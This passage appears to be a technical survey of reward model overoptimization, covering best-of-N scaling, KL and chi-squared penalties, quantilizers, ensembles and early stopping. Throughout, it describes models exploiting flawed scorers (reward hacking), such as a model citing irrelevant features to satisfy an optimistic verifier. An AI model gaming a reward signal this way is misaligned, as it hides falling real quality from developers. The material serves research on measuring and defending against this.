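The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the search method, the scorer's size and its training data. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the base model's level at twice that $d$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gold score peaks at 100 samples, the whole gain would be lost at about 5 million samples.

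Larger scorers and more data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given gold score, so the same $K$ doesn't mean the same amount of overoptimization under both methods. Penalizing KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

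Independent normal errors can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that, with such errors, the expected gold score is a fixed fraction of the rise in the small scorer's rating, as in Bayesian shrinkage. The gold score would then be lower than the rating suggested, but it would never fall. So the small scorers' errors must have had heavier tails or been related to the quality of the output.

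*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these curves with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the highest gold score that any search can reach grows like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their model, outputs have independent normal true rewards, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all outputs relevant. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other output, so the search can gain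 no more than the largest of about $2pM$ normal rewards. Combining this with the KL bound gives

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the spread of true rewards. A search whose $K$ exceeds $\ln(2pM)$ can only add inflation.

The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest scorer, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the peak gain. For the larger scorers, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fit far worse in every setting.

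### When the developer knows only the average error

Computing the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ requires knowing the width of the error distribution. Developers more often know the root mean squared error, which they can measure on a sample of the base model's outputs, but it can be very different from the width.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the scorer is right except on one kind of output, which the base model produces once in 10,000 samples. These outputs are worth 0 but score 1, while all others are worth 0.5. The root mean squared error is only 0.01, and a test on 1,000 outputs would miss the flaw 90% of the time. Best-of-100 sampling picks a worthless output 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always.

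With 10,000 samples, the average inflation is therefore 0.63, whereas normal errors with a standard error of 0.01 would produce 0.04. The sub-Gaussian bound still holds because the error is bounded, but its width is 0.23 rather than 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.94.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what a developer can guarantee knowing only the root mean squared error $s$ on the base model's outputs. Best-of-N can make an output at most $N$ times as likely as it was. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

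$$E_P|\varepsilon|=E_Q\!\left[\frac PQ|\varepsilon|\right]\le\sqrt{E_Q\!\left[\Big(\frac PQ\Big)^2\right]}\;s\le\sqrt N\,s.$$

This is essentially the worst-case growth law for errors with a known standard error, applied to a model's outputs. For any $N$, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-N loses nearly this much true reward. The worst case changes with $N$. In the example, a one-in-10,000 flaw does the most damage relative to $\sqrt N\,s$ at around 10,000 samples.

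A wide search also has a benefit, because a good output may be rare. Let $P^*$ be a policy that the developer would like to match, and let its coverage coefficient $C$ be the average of $P^*/Q$ over its outputs. If the good outputs are one in 50 of the base model's, $C$ is 50. Leaving out constants, with rewards between 0 and $R$, the loss compared with $P^*$ is at most

$$\frac{RC\ln(R/s)}{N}+\sqrt N\,s.$$

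The first term falls as the search finds better outputs, and the second grows as it finds worse errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best $N$ is proportional to $(RC/s)^{2/3}$, and the loss at that $N$ is proportional to $(RCs^2)^{1/3}$.

No method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt C\,s$, and best-of-N doesn't reach this limit in general. If a better scorer makes $s$ a thousand times smaller, the best possible guarantee improves a thousandfold, but best-of-N's guarantee improves only about a hundredfold. Best-of-N comes close to the limit when no output is many times more likely under $P^*$ than under the base model.

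### Separating compute from caution

In best-of-N, the number of samples sets both how much the search finds and how far it trusts the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution that maximizes

$$E_P[\text{score}]-\frac\beta2\,E_Q\!\left[\Big(\frac PQ-1\Big)^2\right].$$

The second term is a chi-squared penalty. It limits the same average of $(P/Q)^2$ that appears in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, so it directly limits how much scorer error the search can pick up. The solution makes an output with score $r$ more likely by the factor

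$$\frac PQ=\max\!\left(0,\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The method first draws $N$ outputs and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the outputs one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one it accepts. An output with the highest possible score has the best chance of being accepted but isn't always returned.

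Apart from constants, the loss compared with $P^*$ is at most

$$\sqrt C\,s+\beta C+\frac{s^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=s/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal and matches the best possible guarantee. The method needs somewhat more than $R/\beta$ samples, and drawing more doesn't weaken the guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no output becomes more than 11 times as likely as it is under the base model. In the earlier example, the worthless outputs would then appear at most 0.11% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

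A quantilizer, an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, limits the factor more simply. It picks an output at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base model's distribution, as ranked by the scorer. Each of these outputs becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so for any harm $h$ that is never negative,

$$E_P[h]\le\frac1q\,E_Q[h].$$

If the base model causes an average harm of 0.001 per output, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ causes at most $1/q=100$ times as much, or 0.1 per output on average. This bound needs no assumption about what the scorer fails to measure. It also holds for best-of-N with $1/q$ replaced by $N$, so drawing more samples weakens the bound for best-of-N but not for a quantilizer with fixed $q$.

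| Rule | Limit on how much likelier an output can become | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $N$ | 10,000 for 10,000 samples |
| Quantilizer | $1/q$ | 100 for $q=1\%$ |
| Chi-squared penalty | $1+R/\beta$ | 11 for $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ |
| KL penalty | $e^{R/\beta}$ | 22,000 for $R=1$, $\beta=0.1$ |

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with their method on grade-school math (GSM8K), math and chemistry exam questions (MMLU) and harder math problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples. Each cell lists best-of-N first, then their method.

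| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the table uses the best $\beta$ for each case but a fixed number of samples for best-of-N. The clearest benefit came with the weakest scorer on GSM8K, where best-of-N improved accuracy at first and then made it worse than the base model's. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did well elsewhere because these answers are simply right or wrong. The ideal policy then makes every right answer more likely by the same factor, and best-of-N is nearly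 optimal in that case.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives much weaker protection than a chi-squared penalty when the scorer's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$. A model could behave like the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce only outputs whose error exceeds one million. In the base model, such outputs have a probability of $10^{-18}$. The KL divergence is

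$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-18}}+0.999\ln0.999\approx0.03.$$

This tiny divergence raises the average score by at least 1,000. If the errors are unrelated to real quality, the outputs are no better than before. With sub-Gaussian errors of width 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26. The chi-squared penalty would be about 500 billion before multiplying by $\beta$, enough to rule this model out.

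According to Yano and colleagues, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that scorer errors dominate among the highest-scoring outputs, especially when the errors have heavy tails, and that a KL penalty can't eliminate the problem. A maximum score limits how much a model can gain from these errors, but that maximum may still be far above any accurate score. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its degree of caution to the tail, from optimistic selection for light tails to pessimistic selection for heavy ones.

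### Wrong answers with more widely spread scores

Heavy-tailed scores are not harmful in themselves, because the highest scores may belong to the best answers. For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose right answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more widely spread. By the usual approximation for the largest of $n$ normal values, the two top scores are equal when

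$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the crossover

$$n^*=\exp\!\left[\frac12\left(\frac{\text{mean gap}}{\text{spread gap}}\right)^2\right],$$

where the mean gap is $\mu_c-\mu_w$ and the spread gap is $\sigma_w-\sigma_c$.

For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the exponent is $1/0.18$, or 5.56, and the crossover $n^*$ is about 260. Beyond $n^*$, the wider spread of the wrong answers' scores outweighs their lower average, and accuracy approaches zero as $n$ grows.

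The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Reducing the spread gap from 0.3 to 0.2 raises $n^*$ from 260 to about 270,000, and increasing it to 0.4 lowers $n^*$ to 23.

It is also only a rough guide to when a search should stop. Yano and colleagues found that it agreed well with the actual peak in their simulations, but the agreement varies from case to case. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3 and half of all answers are right, direct calculation gives the following accuracy.

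| Samples | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 2,800 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 27% |

Accuracy peaks long before $n^*$, at around 15 samples, because the share of right answers is highest at a score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the wrong answers' distribution and falls at higher scores. The average top scores of right and wrong answers actually meet at around 2,800 samples, because $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ overstates the largest of a few hundred normal values.

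A penalty that grows with the search would cancel the effect. If each answer's penalty is $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times the standard deviation of its group's scores, the highest-scoring correct answer ends up at about $\mu_c$ and the highest-scoring wrong answer at about $\mu_w$, so the correct answer stays ahead at any $N$.

But a developer who could tell right answers from wrong ones would simply pick a right one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for reinforcement learning with a checker that passes or fails each answer. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and some wrong ones. The training record contains only the answers and the checker's verdicts, so it would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. No method that uses only this record can reliably detect the wrong answers that passed, or guarantee to make them rarer without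 also making right ones rarer. Independently checking some of the accepted answers removes this limit. Graded scores give more information than pass or fail, but the analyst still has to assume something about how they relate to correctness.

### Stopping early

Yano and colleagues make such an assumption to decide when to stop sampling. Their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for each problem and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. After at least 32 samples, it stops if the lower distribution has the wider spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated $n^*$.

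A test of the method covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, mostly in math and coding, with 10,000 answers per pair. In 11% of pairs, wrong answers had the higher average score, so the method would swap the labels for right and wrong answers. But it would stop a search too early in only 1.4% of pairs. In 71%, right answers had the higher average score and wrong answers had the wider spread, a pattern in which a long enough search does harm.

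Even so, for the four scorers with full results, accuracy over all problems kept rising up to 8,192 samples. It fell only on the subset of problems where reward hacking occurred, from 16–25% at 32 samples to 4–18% at 8,192. Early stopping reduced the number of samples by 21–32% with little change in overall accuracy. It raised final accuracy on the subset by 2 to 6 percentage points, but accuracy there was still well below its level at 32 samples.

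The normal approximation may be one reason the method recovers so little. For one scorer on grade-school math, right answers scored 1.28 points higher on average than wrong ones, and their standard deviation was 0.53 points smaller, which puts $n^*$ at 18. But with the same scorer, accuracy over all problems rose until the end of the test. The scores were skewed toward low values, so part of the wrong answers' wider spread came from answers with very low scores, which a search never selects.

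A developer with some correctly labeled outputs can measure quality at several values of $N$ and use the best one. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune (2025) tunes its settings on validation data in this way. Within the range tested, this avoids assumptions about tails. But a single $N$ for all prompts is a compromise, because the best $N$ for most prompts can be far too high for the minority where wrong answers have the highest scores.

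### Ensembles of scorers

Another approach is to train several scorers, called an ensemble, and subtract a penalty from an output's average score when they disagree about it. That output then needs a higher average score to win, as it would with a lower confidence bound. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

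The limit comes from errors that the scorers share. If each scorer's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of scorers can't reduce the standard deviation below about 0.71. The scorers' disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between them. If all of them overrate long answers, they will agree about those answers, and the penalty for disagreement will be small where the search finds the most inflated scores.

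### Random errors and optimistic errors

During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to produce whatever a scorer consistently overrates, but it can't learn to exploit random errors, because the next similar output may get an error in the other direction. Consistent overrating should therefore be more dangerous than random errors of the same size.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this on a task where a program can calculate the true score of every output exactly. A language model with 4 billion parameters explained why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, and the true score measured whether it cited the features that mattered. Training used either the exact score or a faulty version. One faulty scorer checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant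 ones. Others misread each feature at random with a fixed probability. Where there were two runs, the table shows their average. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.73.

| Scorer used in training | True score afterwards | Faulty scorer's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 | – |
| Optimistic (sufficiency only) | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random misreading, 5% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
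| Random misreading, 30% | 0.64 | 0.46 |

With the optimistic scorer, the model learned to cite seven or eight features when about three were enough, and its rating was almost perfect while its true score fell. Heavy random noise did as much total damage, but it also lowered the ratings, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

Scorer faults that barely changed the ranking of outputs did little harm, even when they shifted the scores. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the other faults after adjusting for training steps that taught the model nothing because all its outputs had the same score. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, scorers that rated too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as scorers that rated too low.

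In a second implementation with other models and settings, the optimistic scorer again did harm in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. The ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. But the optimistic scorer caused a loss of only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Other 2026 work cited in the paper is mixed. Plesner and colleagues found that training can tolerate random errors of up to about 15%, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that randomly rejecting right answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones.

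In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how optimistic scoring errors changed as a model trained longer on open-ended medical and science questions. A language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the same answers without influencing the training. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. At the first checkpoint in medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited. By the end, it unanimously rejected 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the trained model's score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

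With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score was still rising at the end. But a more accurate checker can't correct an incomplete list of criteria. Even with the stronger checker, judges who used the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.
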